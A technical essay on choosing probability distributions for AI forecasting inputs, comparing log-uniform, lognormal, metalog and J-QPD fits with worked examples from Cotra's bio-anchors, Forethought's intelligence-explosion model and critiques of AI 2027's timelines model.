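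The log-uniform inputs contribute little to that result. If life began on every habitable planet, the six ranges in the table would give a median of about 3,000 civilizations and only about a 10% chance of fewer than one. Sandberg and colleagues instead fixed every other factor at the most optimistic published value, and the uncertainty about the origin of life still gave a 41% chance of fewer than one civilization. They also report that replacing the log-uniforms with lognormals didn't change their separate conclusion that the improbable step is probably in our past and not our future. The paper is therefore good evidence for spreading uncertainty over orders of magnitude, but it doesn't favour the log-uniform over other distributions on that scale.

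Some of the paper's bounds are better supported than others. The range for detectability matches the spread of published estimates, and the paper concedes that there are no clear arguments for it. The upper bound on a civilization's lifetime has a better basis. The Drake equation assumes a steady state, but the galaxy is too young for a lifetime of 100 billion years to produce more civilizations than a lifetime of 10 billion years. That bound also matters most, because the lifetime accounts for about three-quarters of the variance that the six log-uniform factors contribute on the logarithmic scale.

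### Dividing a wide range into bands

Cotra had a similar problem with effective horizon length, which is the amount of experience a model needs before it can tell whether a change to its behaviour helped. Her hypotheses based on neural networks calculate training compute as

training FLOP = (FLOP per second of experience) × (seconds per horizon) × (number of horizons),

so a horizon ten times as long needs ten times as much compute. She called this length her biggest source of uncertainty and thought that anything from one second to several years was plausible. A model learning to answer customer service calls gets useful feedback within minutes, and perhaps with every word. But a transformative model may need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution selected for that ability over generations that lasted months or years, so training for it might take equally long horizons.

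She divided the range into three bands, each 3 OOM wide, and used a log-uniform distribution within each:

| Band | Range of horizon lengths | Median horizon | Median compute requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 1,000 seconds | 32 seconds | 1e31 FLOP |
| Medium | 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 8.8 hours | 3e34 FLOP |
| Long | 1 million to 1 billion seconds | 1 year | 1e38 FLOP |

Cotra gives 8.8 hours as the lower end of the long band, but the band's stated width and median imply 1 million seconds, or about 12 days. She chose the lower end of the whole range because it is close to the shortest horizons in current training. The upper end, about 32 years, is longer than people took to grow up and reproduce in the environment where they evolved. She called the division into three bands somewhat arbitrary.

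If the bands had equal weights, they would form a single log-uniform distribution over 9 OOM. Unequal weights let the modeler add information. For example, weights of 50%, 30% and 20% would give each OOM in the short band about 17%, each in the medium band 10% and each in the long band about 7%. The density then has steps at the borders between bands, but multiplying by the other uncertain factors smooths out these steps in the distribution of the compute requirement.

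Cotra also used a log-uniform horizon, from about 1 to 32 years, in a hypothesis that bases the number of parameters on the size of the human genome. She gave its average as about 5 years, which is close to the median, but the mean is nearly 9 years. A modeler who replaced the distribution with a single number would have to choose between the two.

### A range around a best guess

Davidson and Houlden already had a best guess for each input in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation begins when an AI company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, and only the software improves after that.

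The simulation advances one doubling of software at a time. A doubling means any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. Before full automation, software doubles every three months, and dividing this by an initial speed-up gives the length of the first doubling afterwards. Each later doubling takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. The parameter r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The parameter p measures how much extra parallel labour helps: if the amount of labour doubles, the pace of progress doubles p times. As software approaches its limits, r falls in equal steps to zero.

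| Input | Lower bound | Median | Upper bound | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | Log-uniform |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Log-uniform |
| Effect of parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Log-uniform |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 OOM | 11 OOM | 16 OOM | Uniform |

The last row is more like the others than it looks. OOMs are already a logarithmic measure, so a uniform distribution over OOMs makes the possible gain in efficiency log-uniform between 1e6 and 1e16. A log-uniform distribution over the number of OOMs would take the logarithm twice and lower the median distance from 11 to 9.8 OOMs.

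With all four inputs at their medians, the first doubling takes about 11 days and the next takes 3.4% less time. Forethought assumes that software has recently accounted for half of all AI progress, so three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress, or 24 doublings. At a constant 11 days each, 24 doublings would take about nine months. Ten years of overall progress requires 80 doublings, and at the same pace they would take two and a half years. To fit 80 doublings into one year, software progress must accelerate a good deal or start with a larger speed-up.

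The simulation gives a 57% chance that at least three years of progress happens within one year, and an 18% chance that at least ten years does. For the same amounts within four months, the chances are 41% and 12%. When Forethought compares this model with variants, it lists the one-year results as 56% and 17%, and it advises readers to take at most one significant figure seriously.

### How the scale affects the chance of acceleration

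The chance that r exceeds 1, so that progress accelerates at the start, depends heavily on the scale on which the modeler spreads probability between 0.4 and 3.6:

| Distribution of r | Median r | Chance that r exceeds 1 | Chance that r exceeds 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over log r | 1.2 | 58% | 18% |
| Uniform over r | 2.0 | 81% | 38% |
| Uniform over 1/r | 0.72 | 33% | 6% |

The first figure is ln(3.6/1) / ln(3.6/0.4), or 1.28/2.20. On the r scale, values above 1 cover 2.6 of the 3.2 units between the bounds. On the 1/r scale, the bounds are 0.28 and 2.5, and acceleration requires a value below 1.

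One reason to use 1/r comes from the growth model behind the simulation, in which r = λα/β. λ measures how far extra researchers avoid duplicating one another's work, α measures the importance of thinking relative to computing power for experiments, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If λα is fixed, β is proportional to 1/r. With Forethought's median of 0.3 for λα, the bounds on r imply that β lies between 0.083 and 0.75, and progress accelerates if β is below 0.3. A modeler who regards every β in that range as equally likely gets the 33% figure.

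Forethought draws r and p (which equals λα) independently and calculates β from them, because the best evidence concerns r itself. Researchers can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If the evidence shows that r is 2, a high draw for λα should go with a high β to keep their ratio at 2. Drawing λα and β independently would ignore this relationship.

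That is a good reason to draw r and not its components, but it doesn't settle which scale to use. The same data could be used to estimate research effort per unit of software growth, which is 1/r. A logarithmic scale treats r and 1/r alike, as it does doubling times and growth rates, so it is the best of the three scales here.

The median matters as much as the scale. A median of 1.2 for r implies a more than 50% chance of acceleration, which rules out 33%. With the median kept at 1.2, a uniform distribution over r from 0.4 to 2.0 gives 63%, and a uniform distribution over 1/r, with r between 0.72 and 3.6, gives 65%. Both are much closer to the log-uniform's 58% than 33% and 81% are. Most of the gap between 33% and 81% therefore comes from fixing the bounds, which makes the median change with the scale.

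### Reasons to use it by default

The main argument for a log-uniform distribution is that people often don't know a quantity's scale, especially when the uncertainty affects an exponent. In one of Cotra's models, a fraction q of the training data goes to skills with a one-second horizon, the same fraction of the rest goes to skills with a ten-second horizon, and so on up to a billion seconds. If q is 0.8, the effective horizon is about 15 minutes. If q is 0.2, it is 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long. Sandberg and colleagues make a similar argument about the origin of life, where the rate of a chemical transition may fall exponentially with the size of the molecules. Moderate uncertainty about size then becomes uncertainty over many orders of magnitude in the rate.

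A log-uniform also avoids a peak that the modeler can't justify. If someone fits a lognormal with 1e26 FLOP as its 5th percentile and 1e36 as its 95th, the density is 13% per OOM at 1e31 and 3.4% at either of those percentiles, so requirements near 1e31 FLOP are treated as almost four times as likely as those near 1e26. That peak is reasonable if the modeler has a reason to expect a value near the middle, but not if 1e31 is only the midpoint of two guesses.

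The third advantage is transparency. Forethought's range for the initial speed-up runs from 2 to 32, which is four doublings, so each doubling has a 25% chance. A reader who thinks a speed-up below 4 is impossible can see that excluding those values would remove a quarter of the draws. Working out the effect of the same change on a lognormal requires a calculator.

### Reasons to avoid it

The most obvious fault of a log-uniform distribution is that its probability drops abruptly to zero at the bounds. In the example with bounds of 1e26 and 1e36 FLOP, the requirement has a 10% chance of lying in the last order of magnitude below 1e36 and no chance of lying in the next one. If the system hasn't arrived by year 9, the model gives a 100% chance that it will arrive in year 10. Few people are certain enough about an upper bound to accept that. A lognormal with the same bounds as its 5th and 95th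 percentiles gives a 47% chance.

The flat middle of a log-uniform distribution is a worse fault when someone has worked hard on a best guess. For r, Forethought began with an estimate of 1.4 from the efficiency of training computer vision systems. It doubled this to 2.8 to count improvements in capability, then raised it to about 4 to allow for gains after the main training run. It lowered the estimate to 3 for slower growth in computing power for experiments, to 1.7 for the fixed scale of hardware, and to 1.2 for ideas becoming harder to find before full automation. It then set the bounds by dividing and multiplying 1.2 by three. On a logarithmic scale, the resulting distribution makes values near 0.41 and 3.5 just as likely as values near 1.2, which should be more likely if the chain of estimates is at all informative.

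The numerical estimates of the initial speed-up were 10, 28, 21 and 15, plus a pair of 5 for a somewhat less capable AI and 417 for a more capable one. A quarter of the model's draws are below 4, lower than any of these estimates. Forethought says it chose a conservative range because earlier AI systems may already have found the easiest improvements. That justifies a lower median, but a lognormal could have that lower median and put less probability at the edges of the range.

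A modeler also loses information by adding ranges. Forethought estimated 2 to 6 OOM between the efficiency of the AI's training and that of human learning, and 4 to 10 OOM between human learning and the limits of software. Adding the lower bounds and then the upper bounds gives 6 to 16. A uniform distribution over the total puts 20% below 8 OOM. But if the two stages are independent and each is uniform, the chance of a total below 8 OOM is only 8%, because both would have to be low. The chance above 14 OOM also falls from 20% to 8%. The uniform total is better only if the errors in the two stages tend to go in the same direction.

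The same problem affects any product. Suppose the number of parameters and the amount of data a system needs are independent and each log-uniform over 3 OOM. Their product covers 6 OOM, but its distribution on the logarithmic scale is a triangle. The lowest OOM has a 6% probability, compared with 17% under a log-uniform, and the middle two have 56% instead of 33%. A modeler can't use log-uniform distributions for both factors and their product unless the factors are related in some special way. A log-uniform is therefore easier to defend for a factor than for the total compute requirement.

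Finally, a log-uniform distribution gives arbitrary answers when its bounds are arbitrary. Sandberg and colleagues describe an argument by the physicist Max Tegmark, who took the distance between independently arising civilizations to be log-uniform. If there is no other civilization in our galaxy, the distance is more than about 1e21 metres. The edge of the observable universe is only 6 OOM further, with endless OOM beyond it, so he concluded that we are probably alone in the observable universe. But with an upper bound of 1e33 metres, the chance of a neighbour within the observable universe would be 50%, and with a bound of 1e121 metres it would be 6%. Brian Lacki suggested spreading the probability evenly over the logarithm of the logarithm of the distance, which gives less weight to enormous distances but still requires choosing bounds.

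### How to spread belief after learning a bound

The same issue arose in a dispute over Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) imagined that computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016, so that projects that actually used about 1e23 FLOP could have used 1e35. He described five things that developers might then have built with the ideas of 2020, including a network the size of a human brain that learns tens of thousands of video games and a simulation of evolution in a virtual world. He estimated a 90% chance that transformative AI would have followed by the end of 2020. Cotra's distribution gives about 50%, because its median is near 1e35 FLOP.

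Even an 80% probability that 1e35 FLOP is enough would bring her median forward by about ten years, to around 2040. Kokotajlo moved 30 percentage points of probability from requirements above 1e35 FLOP to those below it, in proportion to the probability already there. The compute level that had 30% of the probability below it then has 48%. He pointed out that this creates an obviously silly drop at 1e35 FLOP. Someone who thinks 1e35 is probably enough should expect the probability to taper off before that point, which would make the forecast slightly earlier still.

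Some replies questioned the 90%. Rohin Shah asked about the proposal to search for a working simulated brain. He said the same kind of search for a worm with 302 neurons would cost about $3, but he hadn't heard of anyone succeeding. He thought reproducing what evolution had designed could need more than 12 extra orders of magnitude of compute. Kokotajlo answered that a worm may be harder to simulate per neuron, because its genes can specify each neuron individually.

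Other commenters asked where the probability should go if he was right about 1e35 FLOP. They argued that spreading it in proportion assumes that the new evidence affects every remaining possibility equally. Suppose there is a 50% chance that new ideas arrive soon and fewer than 7 extra OOM are enough. Otherwise, there is a 25% chance that current methods keep working as they scale up and the system needs 7 to 12 OOM, and a 25% chance that they don't and it needs more than 12. Now we learn that current methods do scale. That doesn't affect the chance of new ideas, which stays at 50%, so the whole 25% from above 12 OOM moves to the range from 7 to 12. Spreading it in proportion would instead raise the chance of needing fewer than 7 OOM to 67%.

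Kokotajlo accepted the logic but doubted that the requirement under current methods falls neatly between 7 and 12 OOM. He argued that if 12 OOM are enough, 10 or 11 probably are too, and that someone who gives an 80% chance that 12 are enough should give at least 50% to 9 and perhaps 25% to 6. Those figures imply about 4% per OOM up to 6, 8% from 6 to 9 and 10% from 9 to 12, so they don't describe a log-uniform distribution either.

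The commenters' point seems correct, and it shows a limit of the log-uniform distribution. The distribution gives the probability of each order of magnitude, but not why the requirement might fall there. When new evidence arrives, the modeler can only rescale the distribution. If a low requirement and a high one would have different causes, modeling those causes separately is better.

### When a lognormal serves better

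A lognormal is usually the better choice when there is an argument for a central value, or when the quantity is a product of several uncertain factors. Both are true of r. A lognormal with a median of 1.2, and 0.4 and 3.6 as its 5th and 95th percentiles, gives a 61% chance that r exceeds 1, against 58% for the log-uniform, and a 15% chance that r exceeds 2.4, against 18%. It also gives a 5% chance that r exceeds 3.6, while the log-uniform gives those values no probability. The choice hardly affects the chance of acceleration, but it matters more for the most extreme outcomes, which depend on high values of r.

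A lognormal also suits bounds that mark values the modeler would find surprising but not impossible. The modeler then has to say which percentiles the bounds represent. If 1e26 and 1e36 FLOP are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the requirement, the lognormal gives a 16% chance that 1e28 is enough. If they are the 10th and 90th, it gives 22%. A log-uniform between the same bounds gives 20%, so not specifying the percentiles can matter more than the choice of distribution family.

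The log-uniform is reasonable when the bounds are close to real limits and there is no reason to think one OOM between them is more likely than another. Within one of Cotra's bands, for example, there is little reason to think a horizon of 10 seconds is more likely than one of 100. The log-uniform is also fairly harmless when the input is one of many factors in a product, because the other factors smooth out its edges. It is least suitable when a single wide input determines the forecast, as the compute requirement does in the threshold model. In that case, a modeler who doubts that the distribution should have a central peak can keep the middle flat and let the probability taper over an OOM or two beyond each bound.

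## Fitting a distribution to an expert's quantiles

An expert can rarely write down a probability distribution for an input, but can usually answer a question such as "What value does the input have only a 10% chance of exceeding?" The answers are quantiles of the expert's beliefs. Three or four quantiles leave most of the distribution unspecified, so the modeler fills in the rest with a formula. This can change a forecast without anyone noticing, because fitting software returns a smooth curve whether or not the expert would agree with it.

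### The elicitation procedure

Most methods follow the same steps:

1. Define the quantity precisely enough that someone could later check the answer.
2. Ask the expert for several percentiles.
3. Choose a family and fit it to the answers.
4. Calculate probabilities that the expert never stated, especially in the tails, and show them to the expert.
5. Change the percentiles or the family until the expert accepts the result.

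The standard protocol is the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed at the University of Sheffield. A facilitator gives several experts a written summary of the evidence and some practice in judging probabilities. Each expert then works alone, giving the lowest and highest plausible values first, then the median, then the quartiles. Asking for the range first makes experts less likely to settle on a best guess and keep their other values too close to it.

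The facilitator fits a distribution to each expert's answers, shows all the curves together and asks the experts to explain their differences. The group then agrees on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The result is one distribution that the experts have discussed, rather than an average of their separate curves.

The practice and the feedback matter because people tend to give ranges that are too narrow. When Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time, the ranges missed it more than 40% of the time.

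The quantity can also be hard to define. *AI 2027*'s timelines model needed a doubling time for the time horizon. METR's data gave about 7 months for 2019 to 2025 but 3.5 months from 2024 onward. The pseudonymous physicist titotal objected in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025) that the modelers had estimated the current doubling time when they needed the long-term one. Lifland and Jurkovic had chosen a median of 4.5 months, which, according to a note added in December 2025, describes the current rate "extended as a long-term trend". An expert could reasonably give different percentiles for the current and long-term doubling times.

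### A lognormal from two percentiles

A lognormal has two parameters, so two percentiles determine it. Let q₁ and q₂ be the stated values, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points on a standard normal distribution with the same probabilities below them. For the 10th and 90th percentiles these are −1.28 and 1.28. The standard deviation and the median, both on the logarithmic scale, are

σ = (log q₂ − log q₁) / (z₂ − z₁)

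μ = log q₁ − z₁σ.

When the two percentiles are equally far from the 50th percentile, the median is the geometric mean of the stated values. Lifland and Jurkovic's interval of 2.5 to 9 months gives a median of √(2.5 × 9), or 4.7 months, slightly above the 4.5 they give. The standard deviation is 0.22 orders of magnitude.

Asking for a third quantile tests whether the chosen family fits. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* estimates how much computation an AI would need to produce writing indistinguishable from a person's. One input is how many times more text human judges would need than an ideal reasoner to tell the two apart. Informed by an internal poll, Epoch AI used a lognormal with a median of 53.1, a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th percentile of 290. A lognormal's median equals the geometric mean of its 15th and 85th percentiles, which here is 53.4, so one lognormal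 matches all three values almost exactly. This distribution also implies a 1% chance that judges would need more than about 2,400 times as much text.

Now suppose an expert gives 1e27, 1e29 and 1e33 FLOP as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of a compute requirement. The expert thinks a moderate requirement is most likely but sees several ways in which it could be much higher. The distance from the median is 2 OOM on the low side and 4 OOM on the high side. A lognormal is symmetric on the logarithmic scale, so it can match any two of the three answers but not all of them:

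| Percentiles used for the fit | What the lognormal implies | What the expert said |
|---|---|---|
| 10th and 90th | Median of 1e30 | Median of 1e29 |
| 10th and 50th | 90th percentile of 1e31 | 90th percentile of 1e33 |
| 50th and 90th | 10th percentile of 1e25 | 10th percentile of 1e27 |

Modelers usually fit the lognormal to the 10th and 90th percentiles, since they often ask only for an 80% interval. The expert sees a 50% chance that 1e29 FLOP is enough, but the lognormal fitted this way gives 33%. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the fitted median arrival date is a year later than the expert's.

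A compromise fit can still miss the expert's upper tail. SHELF's software fits a family by least squares, minimizing the squared differences between the fitted and stated probabilities. For this expert, the best lognormal has a median of about 1e29.2 FLOP (10 to the power of 29.2), which is close to the stated median. But its 90th percentile is about 1e31.9, and it gives only a 4% chance of a requirement above 1e33, where the expert gave 10%.

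### Fitting all three percentiles with a metalog

Thomas Keelin and Bradford Powley introduced quantile-parameterized distributions in 2011 to solve this kind of problem. They defined these distributions by a formula for the quantiles, whereas most families start from a formula for the density. The quantile formula is a sum of fixed functions with adjustable coefficients. Each stated percentile gives one linear equation in those coefficients, so a spreadsheet can solve for them without an iterative search.

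The metalog, which Keelin published in 2016, is the most widely used of these families. Its three-term version is

M(y) = a₁ + a₂ ln(y/(1 − y)) + a₃ (y − 0.5) ln(y/(1 − y)),

where M(y) is the value with probability y below it. The first two terms alone form a logistic distribution, which is a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than a normal. The coefficient a₁ is the median, a₂ sets the width, and a₃ stretches one side and compresses the other.

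The expert is uncertain about orders of magnitude, so M(y) should be the base-10 logarithm of the requirement. At the median, ln(y/(1 − y)) is zero, which gives a₁ = 29. At the 10th and 90th percentiles it is −2.197 and 2.197, so the other two equations are

29 − 2.197a₂ + 0.879a₃ = 27

29 + 2.197a₂ + 0.879a₃ = 33.

Subtracting the first from the second gives a₂ = 1.365, and adding them gives a₃ = 1.138. To simulate the requirement, the modeler draws y uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and puts it into the formula. For example, y = 0.73 gives 1e30.6 FLOP.

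The modeler also has to check that the fit is feasible, meaning that M(y) rises all the way from y = 0 to y = 1. If it falls anywhere, the value at some percentile is below the value at an earlier percentile, which is impossible. A three-term metalog is feasible when the absolute value of a₃ is less than 1.667 times a₂. Here it is 0.83 times a₂. With 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, the median must therefore lie between about 17% and 83% of the way from the 10th to the 90th. This expert's median is a third of the way along.

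If the expert had instead given a median of 1e27.5 FLOP with the same outer percentiles, the equations would still have a solution, but its values would fall from 1e27.2 at the 5th percentile to 1e27.0 at the 10th and 1e26.8 at the 20th. A simulation that only drew values from the formula would run without an error, but its outputs would not have the percentiles the expert stated.

### Why more percentiles can make the fit worse

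In the feasible example, the base-10 logarithm of the metalog's 99th percentile is 29 + 1.365 × 4.595 + 1.138 × 0.49 × 4.595 = 37.8, so the percentile is 1e37.8. The lognormal through the same outer percentiles has its 99th at 1e35.4, which is lower by a factor of more than 200. No one asked the expert for a 99th percentile, so the difference comes from extending two different formulas beyond the highest percentile the expert gave.

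An expert who sees the 37.8 might object and put the 99th percentile at 1e36. A metalog with a fourth term, a₄(y − 0.5), can pass through all four percentiles, but it is infeasible because it puts the 1st percentile at 1e27.1, above the 10th. The coefficients that pull in the upper tail also bend the lower one.

Adding quartiles can have even stranger effects. A metalog with five terms, the last being a₅(y − 0.5)², can match the original three percentiles and both quartiles. The table shows two sets of answers that differ only in the 75th percentile:

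| 10th | 25th | 50th | 75th | 90th | Implied 99th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e27 | 1e28 | 1e29 | 1e30.5 | 1e33 | 1e40.4 |
| 1e27 | 1e28 | 1e29 | 1e31 | 1e33 | 1e35.3 |

Both fits are feasible. Few experts could say whether their 75th percentile is 3e30 or 1e31 FLOP, yet that choice moves the 99th percentile by 5 orders of magnitude. The formula overfits because it has as many coefficients as there are answers, so it reproduces any rounding errors in the answers and magnifies them in the tails.

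Modelers usually avoid this problem by asking for more percentiles than the formula has terms and fitting by least squares, so that no single answer determines the curve. If the forecast depends on the tail, the modeler should also ask about it directly, for example, "What is the chance that 1e35 FLOP would not be enough?" An extra term is worth adding only if the expert can explain the feature it gives the curve. If the expert is torn between two theories, their beliefs may have two peaks, which a mixture of two distributions represents better than a more flexible curve.

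### A family that always fits three percentiles

Christopher Hadlock and Eric Bickel published the Johnson quantile-parameterized distribution, or J-QPD, in 2017. It takes a low percentile, the median and the matching high percentile, and gives a valid distribution for any three increasing values within its bounds. One version has only a lower bound, which suits positive quantities such as FLOP, and another has two bounds, which suits inputs such as the share of tasks automated. The trade-off for guaranteed validity is that the modeler can't add more percentiles.

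With a lower bound of zero, the formula for the expert's three answers is

log₁₀ R = 27 + λ sinh(arcsinh(δz) + arcsinh(1.28δ)),

where R is the requirement, z is a draw from a standard normal distribution, δ is 0.872 and λ is 1.789. The function sinh behaves almost like a straight line near zero and bends upward further out, and arcsinh reverses it. At z = −1.28 the two arcsinh terms cancel, which leaves 27. At z = 0 and z = 1.28 the formula gives 29 and 33. Far from the middle it becomes almost linear in z, so each tail is close to a lognormal's, with a different width on each side.

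A simpler method is to join two half-lognormals at the median. Draws below the median use a standard deviation of 2/1.28 = 1.56 OOM, and draws above it use 4/1.28 = 3.12 OOM. The density jumps at the median, but that rarely matters in a simulation.

### How much the family matters

The next table compares these fits, with percentiles given as powers of ten. The last two rows are the chances of arrival by years 2 and 4 in the threshold model.

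| | Lognormal through 10th and 90th | Two half-lognormals | J-QPD | Metalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile | 24.6 | 25.4 | 26.1 | 25.3 |
| 25th percentile | 28.4 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 27.8 |
| Median | 30 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| 75th percentile | 31.6 | 31.1 | 30.9 | 30.8 |
| 99th percentile | 35.4 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 37.8 |
| 99.9th percentile | 37.2 | 38.6 | 40.0 | 42.4 |
| Chance that 1e28 FLOP is enough | 20% | 26% | 31% | 29% |
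| Chance that 1e30 FLOP is enough | 50% | 63% | 65% | 66% |

The three fits that match the expert's median agree to within 5 percentage points in year 2 and 3 points in year 4. The lognormal fitted without the median is 13 to 16 points lower in year 4. For the dates most forecasts report, matching all the stated percentiles therefore matters more than the choice of formula. In the upper tail, however, the three fits differ by more than 3 orders of magnitude at the 99.9th percentile.

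The metalog's upper tail also makes the mean requirement in FLOP infinite, because each further tenfold drop in tail probability adds about 4.5 OOM to the requirement. The simulated mean would keep jumping as the modeler added runs. The threshold model doesn't use the mean, but an estimate of the expected cost of training would.

The width of the interval also affects how much the choice of family matters. The inverse Gaussian, another family for positive quantities, describes how long a randomly drifting process takes to reach a fixed level. For the doubling time of 2.5 to 9 months, an inverse Gaussian with the lognormal's mean and variance has almost the same median, 4.7 months, and both distributions give about a 4% chance of a doubling time below 2 months.

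Lifland and Jurkovic used a much wider 80% interval, 0.5 to 18 months, for the doubling time at a later stage of progress. An inverse Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the lognormal has nearly the same interval, about 0.4 to 19 months, but its median is 2.1 months, compared with 3.0 for the lognormal. The lognormal gives a 0.7% chance that the time horizon doubles in less than about three days, roughly 20 times the chance under the inverse Gaussian. With an interval this wide, the modeler needs the expert's median as well as the two ends, and should ask whether such fast doublings are possible.

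An expert's overconfidence can matter as much as the choice of distribution family. If an expert's 80% range of 1e27 to 1e33 FLOP warrants only 60% confidence, the lognormal's standard deviation rises from 2.3 to 3.6 orders of magnitude, and the chance that 1e28 FLOP is enough rises from 20% to 29%.

### How *AI 2027* turned intervals into inputs

Lifland and Jurkovic wrote down an 80% interval for most inputs and fitted a lognormal whose 10th and 90th percentiles matched the bounds. This method is easy to apply and check, but it doesn't let the forecaster choose the median separately.

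The more complex of their two methods relies heavily on it. This method estimates when an AI system will score 1.5 on RE-Bench, roughly the level of the best human, then adds the months needed to close the remaining gaps between that system and a superhuman coder. For the gap in working without external feedback, Lifland's interval was 0.8 to 45 months, which gives a median of 6 months. For the gap in cost and speed, it was 1 to 48 months, which gives a median of 6.9.

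Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave their own aggregate estimates, which fit the rule less well:

| Gap | Stated median (months) | 80% interval | Median of the lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling complex codebases | 11 | 2.4 to 33.9 | 9.0 |
| Working without external feedback | 18.3 | 1.7 to 58 | 9.9 |
| Managing parallel projects | 2 | 0.7 to 5.3 | 1.9 |
| Specialized skills | 2.4 | 0.5 to 4.7 | 1.5 |
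| Cost and speed | 13.5 | 4.5 to 36 | 12.7 |
| Other gaps | 14.7 | 2 to 58.8 | 10.8 |

In every row, the lognormal's median is lower than the stated one. The stated medians add up to 62 months and the lognormal medians to 46. Lifland and Jurkovic describe drawing all of these gaps from lognormals fitted to the intervals. If the simulation treated FutureSearch's estimates that way, its simulated progress was faster than the forecasters expected. A metalog fitted to the logarithm of each gap could match all three numbers in every row.

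Some of the intervals came from combining rougher ones. For the feedback gap, Lifland started with 1 to 18 months for removing a method that lets the AI make many attempts and keep the best. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because removing that method goes only part of the way to tasks that are very hard to evaluate. He then multiplied by 10% to 50%, because earlier progress would have closed much of the gap. The AI model o3-mini gave the result as roughly 0.8 to 45 months, which seemed about right to him.

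If the three ranges are 80% intervals for independent lognormals, their medians multiply and their squared widths add on the logarithmic scale. The product then has a median of 4.2 months and an 80% interval of 0.7 to 27 months. Lifland's figures are noticeably higher, so they don't follow from the three ranges under this assumption, though he may have had good reasons to prefer them.

Adding several lognormals also requires a decision about correlation. Take two gaps, each with an interval of 1 to 36 months and therefore a median of 6. If they always rise and fall together, the median total is 12 months. If they are independent, it is about 17, because a single long gap can make the total long. As titotal pointed out, the median of such a sum is generally larger than the sum of the medians. Lifland and Jurkovic drew the gaps with a positive correlation, reasoning that if one capability is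 hard to achieve, the others probably are too. That choice is reasonable, and it brings the median total closer to the sum of the medians.

A lognormal fitted to dates also needs a starting point, and the choice changes the median. Lifland's 80% interval for reaching the RE-Bench score ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Counted from April 2025, that is 5 to 69 months, which puts the fitted median in October 2026. Counting from January 2025 instead gives 8 to 72 months and moves the median to January 2027. Anyone who fits a lognormal to dates should state the starting point along with the percentiles.

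The report also showed a logistic curve, fitted to past RE-Bench scores, that reached 1.5 sometime in 2026. After reading the code, titotal found that the simulation didn't use this curve but drew the date from the forecasters' intervals. Jurkovic's interval ended in November 2026 and Lifland's in 2031, although both had seen the same curve. According to titotal, Lifland said that the curve had "informed" the intervals. Adjusting a fit by judgment is normal in elicitation, but readers need to see the adjustment, or they will trust the result as if it came from the data alone.

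### Inputs that had no distribution

Some inputs in *AI 2027*'s model had no distribution. In the simpler method, every run began with a time horizon of exactly 15 minutes, although METR's graph showed error bars around that figure. In every run with accelerating growth, each doubling took exactly 10% less time than the one before. titotal objected to both fixed values, especially the 10%, which the modelers had hardly justified.

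Leaving the starting horizon fixed probably did little harm. Lifland's interval for the horizon required for a superhuman coder, 1 month to 1,200 years, covers 13.8 doublings. If the starting horizon had an independent 80% interval of 7.5 to 30 minutes, or one doubling either way, the 80% interval for the number of doublings still needed would be 14.0 doublings wide instead of 13.8. Jurkovic's interval for the required horizon was narrower, at 16 to 4,000 hours, but the same change would only increase the width from 8.0 to 8.2 doublings.

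The 10% is another matter. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

T × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

months. Going from 15 minutes to Lifland's median requirement of 10 years takes 16.3 doublings. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and no speed-up from AI doing AI research, the formula gives these times:

| Reduction per doubling | Months until the required horizon |
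|---|---|
| None | 73 |
| 5% | 51 |
| 8% | 42 |
| 10% | 37 |
| 15% | 28 |
| 20% | 22 |

Reducing the 10% to 5% delays arrival by more than a year, and doubling it to 20% brings it forward by more than a year. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, infinitely many doublings take only 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, whatever horizon the simulation starts from. A Reddit user cited by titotal changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and still got a median arrival in 2035.

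The blogger Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, agreed that essentially all the parameters should be uncertain, but said the same is true of most timeline forecasts and that more uncertainty makes both slow and fast progress more likely. In his view, the model's mix of growth curves was meant to represent the uncertainty as a whole. Lifland gave 45% to accelerating growth, 45% to steady growth and 10% to slowing growth, in which each doubling takes 10% longer. The reduction per doubling therefore did have a distribution, with three possible values. Under the same assumptions as the table, these correspond to 37, 73 and 168 months. The results are widely spread, but the distribution gives no probability to a reduction of 5% or 20%, and there is no evidence for choosing these three values over others.

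Lifland added uncertainty about the 10% in May 2025, before titotal published the critique, and the median arrival date moved by just one month. The input may still matter, because faster and slower values can largely cancel at the median while widening the range. Lifland's list of changes gives only their effects on the median. The largest effect, 13 months, came from modeling diminishing returns to software research.

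### Lifland's reply

In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (December 2025), Lifland and his colleagues accepted that their thinking about accelerating growth had been underdeveloped when they published the model, but said they should have given it a probability above 45%. They argued, among other things, that an AI much better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so if a finite amount of progress can produce such an AI, doublings of the time horizon must eventually get easier.

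They also defended the model's behaviour when the starting horizon changes. The difficulty of a doubling should depend on how capable AI already is, so someone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. With a 10% reduction per doubling, lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 7.5 raises the first doubling time from 4.5 months to 5. This answers the nanosecond example, but it also shows that the two inputs can't be independent, so a modeler who put a distribution on the starting horizon alone would get the wrong answer.

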